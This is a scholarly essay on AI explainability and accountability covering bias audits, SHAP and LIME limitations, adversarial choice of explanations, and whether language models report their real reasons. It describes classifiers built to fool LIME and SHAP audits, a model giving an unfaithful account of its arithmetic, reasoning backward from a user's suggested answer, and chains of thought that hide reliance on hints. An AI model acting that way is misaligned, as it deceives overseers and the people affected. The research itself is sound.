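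The ratio alone can mislead in small samples. If both groups had the same chance of approval, a gap of 18 points or more would appear in only about one of every hundred audits of this size, so chance is an unlikely explanation here. If an auditor instead looked at ten people in each group and found six approvals in one and four in the other, the ratio would be worse, at 0.67. But two groups with the same chance of approval would produce a gap at least that large about half the time.

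Even a reliable gap in approvals does not show what caused it. Suppose each group has 100 people, and the lender approves 90 per cent of those with low debts and 30 per cent of those with high debts in either group. If 50 people in the first group have low debts, that group gets 45 + 15 = 60 approvals. If only 20 people in the second group have low debts, it gets 18 + 24 = 42. The lender treats people with similar debts alike, and the whole gap comes from the difference in debts. Whether that excuses the lender depends on how well debt predicts default, and on whether another rule would predict it nearly as well while refusing fewer people in the second group.

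In *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues still value statistics, because some subtle forms of discrimination appear only in aggregate. But they say such evidence cannot show who was at fault in any one decision. If the audit finds a ratio of 0.70, the refused applicant still doesn't know whether a better rule would have approved her.

In areas of American discrimination law such as jury selection, employment and housing, a statistical disparity can be enough to shift the burden to the decision-maker, who must then explain its decisions. An audit used in this way helps a court decide when to demand an explanation, but does not remove the need for one.

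The auditor also has to know who belongs to which group. Organisations may prefer not to collect such data, but a model can infer age, sex or social class from shopping records without being given them. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore recommend that the law let developers collect protected characteristics to check a system, but forbid them to use that information for anything else.

### Reviewing the whole process

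English courts have long checked the decisions of public bodies without asking for a full explanation. Administrative law imposes no general duty to give reasons, although failing to give them is sometimes unlawful. Judges mostly ask whether the official followed a proper process. She must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, and must not hand the whole decision to someone else or appear biased.

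Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, apply this approach to AI in both the public and the private sector. They call a process reviewable if people keep the records that a later reviewer will need, from the decision to buy or build the system to the investigation of complaints. This covers much the same ground as Kroll's idea of traceability. Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into four stages. For the loan that the applicant guaranteed, useful records might look like this:

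| Stage | What it includes | Records that would help the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Defining the problem, assessing the impact, buying software or services | Who decided that a guarantee counts as a debt, and for what reason |
| Model building | Collecting and preparing data, training, testing | Whether the past data included guarantors, and how often they defaulted |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | The debt figure entered for her, the version of the model, and whether an officer looked at the case |
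| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Earlier complaints from guarantors and the lender's response |

These records could help her more than an account of the network's weights. If minutes show that an employee added guarantees to debts to simplify the database, she has a good argument whether or not anyone can explain the model. Cobbe and colleagues think the public cares more about the purpose and effects of a decision-making process than about how a model works. They also object that explanations often leave the affected person to find and challenge the mistake herself, even though she may have had no choice but to deal with the system.

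Their approach has more trouble with proxies. A reviewer who does not understand the model can still check which data the lender supplied, but a network may infer something irrelevant or forbidden from innocent data. Cobbe and colleagues recognise this and include the model's inferences among the things to review. But a reviewer probably could not examine those inferences in a large network without some of the methods this approach is supposed to replace.

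Keeping more records does not always help. An organisation can give a reviewer more documents than she can read, deliberately or because it never asked what she needed, and indiscriminate logging can invade people's privacy. Cobbe and colleagues want records that are relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will judge them. A more ordinary problem is that developers may not think to record a decision that later turns out to matter.

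Kroll adds that a reviewer must be able to tell whether records are genuine. Cryptography also helps with this. If every entry in a log contains a hash of the entry before it, nobody can alter an old entry without changing all the later ones, and an outsider who kept a copy of the latest hash would notice. Someone could still make a false entry, and the log is useful only if someone reads it and someone has the power to act on it.

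Kroll wants organisations to document their requirements, test the finished system against them, and require more than one person to approve a change. Writing documents for the public is useful partly because it forces an organisation to think about how it would defend the system. But he admits that researchers still don't know how to combine these tools in a way that demonstrably supports accountability.

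### When other evidence can replace an explanation

A mathematical guarantee can be better than either a test or an explanation. Suppose the lender wants to promise that a higher income will never lower anyone's score. The lender's formula guarantees this because its weight on income is positive. In a neural network, a developer can guarantee it by allowing no negative weights on any path from income to the score and using units whose output never falls when their input rises. The promise then holds for every applicant, including those no tester would have thought of, and nobody has to understand the rest of the network.

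People trust encryption because mathematicians have proved things about it, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues would like to see more guarantees of this kind. They consider such guarantees the best form of accountability where both the problem and its solution can be stated formally, but they think such cases are rare. Someone has to state the requirement exactly, which is easy for "never lower the score when income rises" but difficult for "treat guarantors fairly".

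Statistical evidence can replace explanation when people agree on what counts as a good outcome and can tolerate some bad ones while the evidence accumulates. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give the example of an automatic landing system that has fewer accidents than human pilots. Statistical evidence also fits strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for the injuries its product causes even if it wasn't careless. An injured person can therefore win compensation without an explanation of how the manufacturer made its decisions.

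Explanation is most useful where the objectives are unclear or the inputs may be wrong, as in the applicant's case. Nobody had publicly decided whether a guarantee is a debt, and the system's average accuracy could not settle the question in her case. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend that, for now, AI systems should have to provide explanations wherever the law would require them from a human. They do not want explanations everywhere, because producing them takes time and money. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients.

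In practice, tests and records are not always separate from explanation. A person can often give reasons for a decision years later, however unreliable her memory, but an AI system stores nothing about its decisions unless someone designs it to. If the lender has kept the applicant's data and the version of the model that scored her, an investigator can change the data one entry at a time to find out what would have altered the result. If the lender has deleted either, nobody can reliably explain the decision.

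### Audit laws and false assurance

Governments have begun to require some of these measures. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers who use automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary that includes ratios like the one above. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. The EU's AI Act requires documentation and automatic logs for high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed these requirements. The GDPR already requires an impact assessment for many automated systems, including those that extensively evaluate people to make significant decisions about them.

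A law can require an audit without setting a standard that the audited tool must meet. New York's law requires employers to measure the ratio but sets no minimum. A hiring tool with a ratio of 0.70 could satisfy that law, although the employer might still face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

The more serious criticism is that a weak audit can make a bad system look safe. Kroll notes that many organisations have suffered data breaches after being certified for good security practice. He also argues that oversight is worthless if the organisation under review can fake its compliance. The lender could easily do so. Suppose it reclassifies 30 of the 58 refusals in the second group as incomplete applications and leaves them out of the data. Its approval rate for that group becomes 42 out of 70, or 60 per cent, and the ratio rises from 0.70 to 1.00, even though it has approved no more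 loans.

An auditor who sees only the lender's summary will miss this, but one who can inspect the original applications may find it. The lender could also give the auditor a fairer model than the one it uses on customers. A published commitment can prevent this, because the auditor can compare it with the model she tested, and customers can demand proof that their scores came from the same model. The value of an audit therefore depends largely on what the auditor is allowed to see, who chooses the data and what happens if the system fails.

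### Buijsman's reply

Buijsman accepts, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter, but denies that an accurate system will ensure good ones. In high-stakes settings, a person usually makes the final decision after seeing the system's output. If a loan officer ignores the software whenever it disagrees with her, the lender gains nothing from its greater accuracy. If she accepts every output, she lets through mistakes she would otherwise have caught. In experiments that Buijsman cites, people made both errors.

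This is a good reason to test the officer and the software together, but a weaker one to demand explanations, because Buijsman concedes that the usual kinds of explanation have so far done little to improve people's decisions. He argues that they have also failed to help people understand the systems, so we cannot learn from the experiments what real understanding would achieve. That may be right, but a hospital choosing a system today can only choose among the explanations that exist.

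His argument that institutions need reasons in order to correct their mistakes is stronger. When Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the motorway, anyone could guess that the moon's colour and shape had caused the error. Subtler mistakes leave no such clue. The officer can say that she relied on the system, but nobody will know what to change unless they know why it erred.

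Kroll could answer that the lender is responsible either way, and a regulator can make it pay without knowing what went wrong inside the model. But preventing the same mistake is a separate aim from compensation, and a fine gives the lender a motive to prevent it but not a method. Buijsman acknowledges that even developers who know why a network fails can usually do little except retrain it on different data, and that the hope of more precise repairs may be partly wishful thinking.

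Buijsman also concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better results despite these difficulties, people who care only about outcomes have no reason to reject it. The arguments from autonomy and self-advocacy remain, but he does not think they rule out opaque AI either, as long as it stays far enough from the final decision.

One of his examples is a system for helping diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It suggests possibilities to consider and tests that would reduce the uncertainty, but leaves the diagnosis to the doctors, who explain it by the results of tests they understand. The software may still influence the diagnosis by steering doctors towards some tests and away from others, but they can at least judge the evidence for themselves.

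In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally examine each scan. Researchers replaced one of them with an AI system that worked independently, and sent a woman for further tests if either the radiologist or the system flagged her scan. This arrangement took less work and found more cancers. Doctors base the diagnosis on the further tests, so they can explain it. But a woman whom only the AI flagged may not be able to learn why she was called back, and Buijsman acknowledges that false alarms can have serious consequences. His solution still includes an unexplained step, though it comes earlier and is less decisive.

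Blackman's 2025 review of the medical debate finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI system that lacks explanations.

In Buijsman's last example, a health insurance company uses software to score each claim and automatically pay those that score high enough. An employee examines the rest without help from the AI and approves many of them. Customers who are paid automatically don't need an explanation, and every rejected customer can ask a person for reasons. A lender could adopt the same design. The applicant who scored 9 would then go to an officer who had not seen her score, and she could explain that her brother makes the payments on the loan she guaranteed.

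This design still needs outcome audits. Suppose two groups each submit 1,000 claims of equal merit, and the software pays 800 from the first group and 500 from the second. Employees examine the rest and reject a fifth of them, for good reasons that they would also have found in many of the claims paid automatically. The first group gets 40 rejections and the second gets 100. All 140 customers could get an honest explanation from the employee who read their claim, but none of those explanations would reveal that the software had sent the second group's claims for review two and a half times as often.

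## Whether a computed explanation can be faithful to a complex model

A lender with an opaque model needs a second program to explain why it refused a loan. The accuracy of such post-hoc explanations matters to all four positions, because accurate ones would weaken the case for readable models, for mechanistic research and for audits.

Counterfactual explanations are easy to check by running the model on the altered data. Feature attributions are harder to check because they divide an output among the inputs, and it is not obvious what a correct division would be. SHAP and LIME, the two best-known methods, divide the output in different ways.

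### How SHAP divides a score

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. It uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's winnings. The members join one at a time, and each is credited with the resulting change in the winnings. A member's share is the average of these credits over every possible order of joining. In SHAP, the features are the members and the model's output is the winnings.

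Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, give the version that most programs use. Let S be a set of features, and let v(S) be the model's average output when those features have the applicant's values and the rest come from a comparison group, called the baseline. With p features in all, the attribution of feature j is

φⱼ = the sum, over every set S without j, of [|S|! × (p − |S| − 1)! ÷ p!] × [v(S and j) − v(S)]

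where |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. With only two features, it is always one half.

Suppose the lender's applicants have an average income of 36 and average debts of 10. The refused applicant has an income of 30 and debts of 15.

| Features that have her values | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 18 − 4 = 14 |
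| Income only | 15 − 4 = 11 |
| Debt only | 18 − 6 = 12 |
| Both | 15 − 6 = 9 |

The score falls from 14 to 11 if income comes first, and from 12 to 9 if it comes second. Income therefore gets −3, and by the same reasoning debt gets −2. The attributions account for the whole difference between her score and the average, since 14 − 3 − 2 = 9.

The order makes no difference here because the formula adds the two contributions. Now suppose the lender takes off another 4 points if someone has both an income below 32 and debts above 12. The applicant's score drops to 5. For simplicity, the baseline is now a single person with an income of 36 and debts of 10, who still scores 14. Income lowers the applicant's score by 3 points if it comes first and 7 if it comes second, so it gets the average, −5. Debt lowers it by 2 or 6 and gets −4. The two numbers still add up to the correct total, but neither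 is the effect of a change she could make. If she raised her income to 36 and kept her present debts, she would score 12, a gain of 7 points rather than 5.

The number of sets doubles with every feature. Twenty features have more than a million, so programs usually work with a sample.

### How LIME approximates a model near one person

LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, replaces the model with a simple formula that is meant to hold only for people like the applicant. A program makes many altered copies of her data, runs the model on each and looks for the weights β that minimise

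average of (β · x′ − f(x′))² + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

Here x′ is an altered copy, f(x′) is the model's output for it, and β · x′ is the simple formula's output. Copies close to her real data count most. The second term keeps the weights small. If the program used this method on the lender's own formula with a very small λ, it would recover the weights 0.5 and −0.4.

With a curved model, the result depends on how far the copies are from the original. Suppose each extra 1,000 of income adds half a point up to an income of 31,000 and nothing after that. For an applicant who earns 30,000, copies with incomes between 29,500 and 30,500 give a weight of 0.5 per 1,000. Copies spread evenly between 25,000 and 45,000 give a weight of about 0.1. The first weight is correct for small changes, but if she relied on it, she would expect a full point from earning 2,000 more and gain only half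 a point.

### Why an attribution may not predict the effect of a change

People often take a positive attribution to mean that increasing the feature would raise the model's output, and a zero to mean that the feature makes no difference. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for a large class of methods, including SHAP, neither conclusion follows.

Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the person's output and the baseline average, as −3 and −2 do above. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of parts that each use one feature, every feature gets the attribution it would get if its part were the whole model. Both properties sound desirable, and SHAP's supporters have often cited them in its favour.

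Together they fix the attribution for any model of this additive kind. It equals the value of the feature's part for this person, minus the average value of that part over the baseline. Suppose the baseline consists of four people, and the income part of a model takes these values:

| Income | Value of the income part |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 |
| 25 | 0.8 |
| 30 | 0.5 |
| 35 | 0.5 |

The average is 0.5, so an applicant with an income of 30 gets an attribution of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Two models with the same four values would both give her this attribution, even if they treated a small rise in her income differently. At an income of 31, the part might be 0.7 in one model, which would help her considerably, and 0.3 in the other, which would hurt her.

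The reverse can also happen. If the value at an income of 25 were 0.4 instead of 0.8, the average would be 0.4 and her attribution would be 0.1. The model's output for her, and for everyone with an income close to hers, would stay the same. Her attribution would change only because the output at an income of 25 did.

The theorem generalizes this. Suppose a user sees only the attribution and must say whether the model's output rises or falls as the feature increases. She may use any rule, including a random one. Her lowest probability of being right across all models whose output rises, plus her lowest across all models whose output falls, is at most 1. She can reach 1 without the attribution by tossing a coin (0.5 + 0.5) or always answering "rises" (1 + 0), so by this measure the attribution is no better than a guess.

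Bilodeau and colleagues build their proof on this example. They can construct a model with any chosen behaviour near the person and any chosen attribution, so they take one rising model and one falling model that both give an attribution of zero. A user who says "rises" 70 per cent of the time when she sees a zero is right 70 per cent of the time about the rising model and 30 per cent of the time about the falling one.

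This requires two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around the person's value, and some of the baseline must lie outside the range that interests the user. Second, the possible models must be varied enough to include any behaviour inside that range, combined with straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks meet the second condition, but the lender's formula does not. Anyone who knows that the formula is linear can recover the weight of 0.5 by dividing the attribution of −3 by the 6 that separates the applicant's income from the average.

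The theorem considers the worst case, and a critic could object that real networks may be better behaved. In one of their two answers, Bilodeau and colleagues took a family of simple curves, ax² − x and its counterparts with higher powers, and drew a at random from a normal distribution. At the point they examined, the sign of the attribution contradicted the slope of the curve more than a quarter of the time.

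They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and picked 20 examples. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded whether the output was higher on average when the feature went up or when it went down. They then tried to predict this from the attributions, and in a second task they tried to predict whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Integrated Gradients is a complete and linear method that adds up the model's slope along a straight path from a baseline to the actual input. LIME and the model's slope at the actual input did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method worked on the images.

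The image results are less worrying than they look, because each feature was a single pixel and few people need to know what one pixel does. The results for tables matter more, because lenders and hospitals use tables. Even there, LIME's successes are of limited use to a lender because, as Bilodeau and colleagues point out, nobody can tell in advance whether a method will work on a given task without already knowing a good deal about the model.

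Their example of what can go wrong is a 2021 study of cancer trials that used Shapley values to decide which eligibility criteria researchers could drop. The study treated values close to zero as a sign that a criterion had no effect on survival results. The theorem may not strictly apply, because each criterion has only two settings, used or dropped. But a value of zero would still be poor evidence of no effect, since a criterion might help in some combinations with other criteria and harm in others, and the effects could cancel out.

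### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. To check whether a model uses a feature that it should ignore, a tester can change the feature at random n times and see whether the output changes. If the model ignores the feature, this test never raises a false alarm. If the output changes by at least ε somewhere in the range, the test detects it with a probability of at least

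1 − (1 − 2ε ÷ (L × δ))ⁿ

where δ is the width of the range and L is the most that the output can change per unit of the feature. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs are enough to detect the change 92 per cent of the time.

The number of runs needed rises steeply when features may act together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features would take about 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90 per cent, and on the same calculation twenty would take about 200 million. The tester also has to know L, because if the output could change ten times as fast, those five runs on one feature would detect the change only 18 per cent of the time.

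Even so, answers to direct questions are a better basis for advice than attributions. A counterfactual explanation answers such a question, and the theorem does not affect it. An American lender that uses SHAP to derive its reasons for refusing an applicant can truthfully tell her which features put her furthest below a comparison group, but it should not let her think that the SHAP values show what she should change.

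### How long a complete explanation would have to be

The limits on SHAP do not rule out a better method. Suzuki and Wang (2026) argue more broadly, in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, that when a task is complex and the model performs well, no explanation of any kind, including text, can be both readable and completely faithful.

Suzuki and Wang call an explanation "completely faithful" if someone could use it to calculate, as precisely as she liked, the probability of every output the model might give. They do not define "readable", assuming only that a readable explanation cannot be too long. A model's weights and code are completely faithful but far too long to be readable. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a person who read day and night for a year could take in about 4 billion bits, while the weights of a model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, usually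 take up 16 billion. The world record for memorising the digits of pi comes to about 233,000 bits.

To find out whether a much shorter explanation could exist, they use two measures from information theory. The log perplexity of an output is the logarithm of 1 divided by the probability that the model gave it. If a model gives the right output a probability of 1/8, the log perplexity is 3 bits, and a better model has a lower figure. The conditional Kolmogorov complexity of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it from the input. Suzuki and Wang prove that

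expected log perplexity + expected length of the explanation ≥ expected conditional Kolmogorov complexity

apart from a constant and a term that grows only with the logarithm of the length.

Someone with a completely faithful explanation can work out the model's probabilities for a given input. If the model gives the right output a probability of 1/8, three more bits are enough to identify it. The explanation and the extra bits together amount to a program that produces the right output, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest such program.

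If the right outputs for some task have an average complexity of 1,000,000 bits, and a good model has an expected log perplexity of 200,000, the explanation needs about 800,000 bits. At seven bits per character, that is about 114,000 characters, or a short book, to describe what the model might do with one input. A much worse model, with a log perplexity of 900,000, could have an explanation of 100,000 bits, or about five pages. The longer explanation cannot consist mostly of regular patterns, because a long but repetitive explanation always has a short equivalent.

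The result applies only to explanations that reproduce all of a model's behaviour, so it does not limit partial explanations of a single decision. For example, "With an income of 32 you would have had the loan" is about fifty characters long and can be true. Suzuki and Wang leave the study of partly faithful explanations to future research. No one can measure the complexity of a real task, either. They infer that language is complex from the fact that no program wrote it well before large models, which is plausible but not proof.

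The theorem also has a limit that matters particularly for decisions about people. A program can always produce an output by containing it, so an output's complexity is never much greater than its length, and neither is the minimum length the theorem sets for an explanation. If a lender's model answers only "approve" or "refuse", each output is a single bit, and the theorem rules out practically nothing. A complete explanation of the lender's network may still have to be enormous, but that would depend on the particular network. For such models, Rudin's point that a short and exact explanation could replace the model is more useful.

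Suzuki and Wang advise regulators to assume that explanations are always incomplete, and developers to explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the purpose. The theorem supports this advice when outputs are long, as with essays, software or pictures. The EU's highest court did not ask for complete explanations in any case.

### Tests on images, and methods that disagree

Researchers had found practical problems before these theorems, many of them with saliency maps. In their simplest form, these maps colour each pixel according to how much a tiny change in it would alter the output. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed "sanity checks", one of which was to replace a trained network's weights with random numbers. A map that depends on what the network has learned should then look quite different, but some methods still produced almost the same picture. They were mostly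 picking out the edges of objects, which are in the image whatever the network does.

*Position* (Karimi, 2026) cites this and later work as evidence that methods with attractive mathematical properties can fail basic tests. Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because a map can change when the weights change and still misrepresent what the network does.

A harder test is whether explanations reveal a fault that nobody has noticed. LIME's inventors gave an encouraging example in 2016, but they knew what fault to expect. They had trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on photographs chosen so that the wolves were in snow, and LIME showed that the classifier was relying on the snow. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models that demonstrably relied on a misleading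 signal in the data, then tested whether three types of explanation would help a user who did not know what the signal was. They concluded that the explanations may be ineffective for this purpose.

Different methods can also give different explanations of the same decision, which researchers call the disagreement problem. It can arise even with the lender's formula. SHAP gives −3 for income and −2 for debt, so both counted against the applicant. Some people instead explain a linear model by multiplying each weight by the person's own figure, which gives +15 for income and −6 for debt, so income counted in her favour. Both calculations are correct, but the first compares her with the average applicant and the second with someone who has no income and no debts.

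SHAP itself has two versions. The usual one fills in the missing features with values from the whole baseline, so it may evaluate the model on people who could hardly exist, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job. The other uses only values typical of people who share the known features. This avoids impossible people, but Bilodeau and colleagues note that it can give a large attribution to a feature the model does not use.

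Suppose applicants from one postcode score 11 on average, compared with 14 for all applicants, because incomes there are low. The lender's formula does not use postcodes, but under the second version, knowing the postcode lowers the expected score by 3, so the explanation will usually attribute part of a low score to the postcode. ProPublica's regression could mislead people about COMPAS in the same way. The second version might still be informative for someone who wants to know whether the lender's decisions disadvantage certain areas more than others.

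Disagreement between methods therefore does not prove that any of them is wrong. But it shows that an attribution means little unless the reader knows what the program compared the person with, and the people who receive attributions often don't know that.

### When the lender chooses the explanation

Having several correct answers is more dangerous if the person choosing among them has something to gain. Raidl, Bordt and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, distinguish between cooperative and adversarial situations. A patient, her doctor and the programmer of a diagnostic system all want to find a cancer early and to have plausible reasons for the diagnosis. A bank and a loan applicant have different interests, and the bank has little reason to give the applicant an explanation that casts doubt on its system.

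*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that a provider in this position wants an accurate model and explanations that nobody can successfully contest, and can usually have both. No single explanation is the true one, and the explanation produced depends on the training data, the exact shape of the model and the choice of method. The provider controls all three, so it can influence the explanations without designing the model to deceive a particular method.

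The lender could do this with SHAP just by choosing the baseline. As with American refusal notices, it can compare the applicant with people who only just passed rather than with all applicants. That group's average score is 10, and on the figures used earlier, her attributions are −2 for income and +1 for debt. She learns that her debts counted in her favour, which is true compared with that group, so she has no reason to mention the loan she guaranteed for her brother.

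An auditor may not be able to detect such a choice. Raidl and colleagues argue that testing explanations for correctness makes little sense when there is no correct explanation to compare them with. An auditor can check that an explanation is consistent with the model's output, but this check would not reveal a more sophisticated deception. In this example the attributions add up, since 10 − 2 + 1 = 9.

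A regulator could remove some of this freedom by prescribing the method and the baseline, or by making the lender commit to them before it receives any applications. But the lender would still control the model. As the example with four incomes showed, changing how the model treats people very different from the applicant can change her attribution without affecting her score. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited a similar weakness by building classifiers that discriminated when given real people's data but not when given the artificial data that LIME and SHAP create. The resulting explanations did not reveal the discrimination.

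This is a strong argument against letting an interested party meet a legal duty with whatever attribution it likes. It is much weaker in a cooperative setting, where an engineer can try several methods and has no motive to stop at the most flattering one. Counterfactuals are somewhere in between, because the lender can still choose a convenient one, but anyone with access to the model can check whether it is true.

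### Whether an inaccurate explanation can still help

Some philosophers think critics ask too much of explanations. Science often explains things with models that everyone knows are false. The ideal gas law treats gas molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract one another. It still predicts pressure quite well in ordinary conditions, and students who learn it understand gases better. A well-known model of vampire bats, which share blood with bats that have failed to feed, assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Those assumptions remove complications and make it easier to see why sharing can be beneficial in the long run.

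On this view, LIME gives an idealised model of a network. The model is simple enough to understand, sets minor influences to zero so that people can ignore them, and concentrates on the pattern that interests the user. The network does not really add up weighted features, but this is then no more an objection to LIME than the attraction between molecules is to the ideal gas model. Páez makes much the same point with his comparison to a subway map.

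This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that an explanation must copy the model's computation or match every output. But an idealisation is useful partly because people know when it stops working. Engineers know that the gas law fails at high pressure, and they have more accurate equations for those conditions. Users of LIME seldom know how far they can move from the applicant's data before the straight line stops fitting the model.

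SHAP fits the comparison less well. A physicist who sets a force to zero is telling her readers that it hardly matters for the purpose. A SHAP value of zero seems to mean the same thing about a feature, but the model's output may still be highly sensitive to that feature. The defence works best for explanations that people have tested against the model on the kind of change they care about. A lender that used LIME could run its model on a few hundred altered applications, record how often LIME's simple formula gave the same decision, and tell the applicant how large the tested changes were.

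### Whether there is a true explanation to find

Karimi argues that explanations do have a ground truth, which is the causal model of the system. He observes that researchers don't agree on how to achieve explainability, and he blames them for neglecting this standard, which he thinks they need. A causal model lists the relevant variables, gives an equation for how each one depends on its direct causes, and specifies the probabilities of outside influences. A person can use it to calculate what would happen if she changed something, and what would have happened in a past case if things had been different.

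He sorts the questions people ask into six kinds, two each about the data, the model and individual decisions. He then offers a proof that anyone with the true causal model can answer all six correctly, under standard assumptions such as the absence of hidden common causes. He also offers a proof that an error in even one equation of the causal model leads to a wrong answer to at least one of the six.

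The second proof depends heavily on how Karimi sets up the problem. He defines a correct answer as the one that the true causal model gives, and he assumes that the six questions can distinguish any two causal models. Given both, it is unsurprising that a wrong model fails somewhere. Karimi denies that his result is a tautology and compares it to the best possible classifier, which statisticians use as a standard although they can rarely build it. He also accepts that discovering causes from data is extremely hard, and that researchers would be exchanging one difficult problem for another. Different causal models can fit the same observations equally well, and the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

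Part of the problem is easier than this suggests, because the developer of the lender's network has every equation in it and can change any input or internal value to see what follows. Karimi counts mechanistic interpretability as a successful example of exact causal discovery. But billions of tiny causes mean nothing to a person, so somebody has to group them into larger concepts, and Karimi concedes that no grouping is correct for every purpose.

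That concession brings his position closer to that of Raidl and colleagues than it first appears. There is a fact about whether an income of 32 would have changed the decision, but there need not be one about whether income or debt was "the" reason. The lender's formula has no hidden causes, yet it gives −3 for income with one baseline and +15 with another.

Karimi's argument is most useful for advising applicants. Moving to a better-paid job resets an applicant's months in the job to zero, and she may not get the loan if the model counts those months. The lender could not learn that these two changes go together from an explanation of the model, even a complete and faithful one.

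## Whether language models can report their own reasons

A lender could also have a language model read each application, make the decision and write the applicant a paragraph explaining it. Nobody would have to choose a baseline or a distance measure, and the applicant could ask follow-up questions. But the lender would still need a way to check whether the paragraph gave the model's actual reasons.

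Reasons that a model writes after making a decision cannot have influenced that decision. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can be part of how the model reaches it.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school. But circuit tracing had found that it used separate routes for the size of the sum and its last digit. One route added a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other used a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

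The model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. When the researchers traced how it had produced the answer 95 in that conversation, they found the same two routes as before.

Other models don't seem to use the school method either. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of helix, a curve that winds round as it climbs. They propose that the models add by turning these points. A clock with ten hours, one for each last digit, illustrates the idea. Moving the hand forward from 0 by 6 and then by 9 takes it round one and a half times to 5, the last digit of 15.

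Anthropic's researchers attribute the mismatch to how models learn. Training adjusted Claude's weights until it got sums right, by whatever method worked, but Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people wrote. Ordinary training doesn't check those explanations against the method the model uses. Some of the relevant information may still be available when the model writes its explanation, because attention heads can carry internal activity forward from earlier positions in the text, but the model has had little training in describing that activity.

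The account still justified the answer, because carrying is a valid method that anyone can use to check that 95 is right, but it did not explain how the model had reached 95. A refused loan applicant gets less from this kind of justification, because "your debts were too high" does not prove that a lender ought to refuse her. If the lender had in fact refused her because of her postcode, she would waste her effort disputing her debts.

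### Why a chain of thought can matter and still leave things out

A language model writes one token at a time, making one pass through a fixed number of layers for each token. Within a pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To do more work on a result it reached in a late layer, the model has to write something down and read it back as input. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concludes that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must pass through the chain of thought, which serves as the model's working memory. For example, if every step took at least one layer, a model with 100 layers could not do 500 dependent steps without writing anything down.

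This argument shows only that the text contains some of the information the model uses. Any reasoning the model can do within its layers can stay out of the text. Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish between tasks on which a model needs to write out its reasoning and tasks on which it only tends to. They also accept that a model could in theory use words with meanings people couldn't decode, although current models mostly use words as people do because they learned from human writing.

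*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model's computation can differ from the reasoning it writes. For example, a model finding the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12 might wrongly write that the third side is 16, then later add "the hypotenuse length of 13" and get the correct total of 30. Using 16 would have given 33, so the model must have corrected the mistake without writing the correction down.

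A chain of thought can also present a calculation in the wrong order. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a result that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that the user had got 4. The model cannot calculate that cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied by 5 to get 4, but the circuit showed that it had obtained 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model's reasoning ended at those instead. On a similar problem that needed only the square root of 0.64, it did the calculation and reached the right answer whatever the user suggested. A reader could not have told from the written steps alone which calculation was genuine.

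### Testing with hints

Few researchers can trace a circuit for every answer, so most test a model's faithfulness from its inputs and outputs. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the usual approach in 2023. In one of their experiments, which Barez and colleagues describe, the prompt included worked examples whose correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B on a new question and argued for it at length without mentioning the pattern. Such biases reduced accuracy by as much as 36 per cent on a set of reasoning tasks.

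Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied a more systematic version in 2025 to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Select the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint and relies on it.

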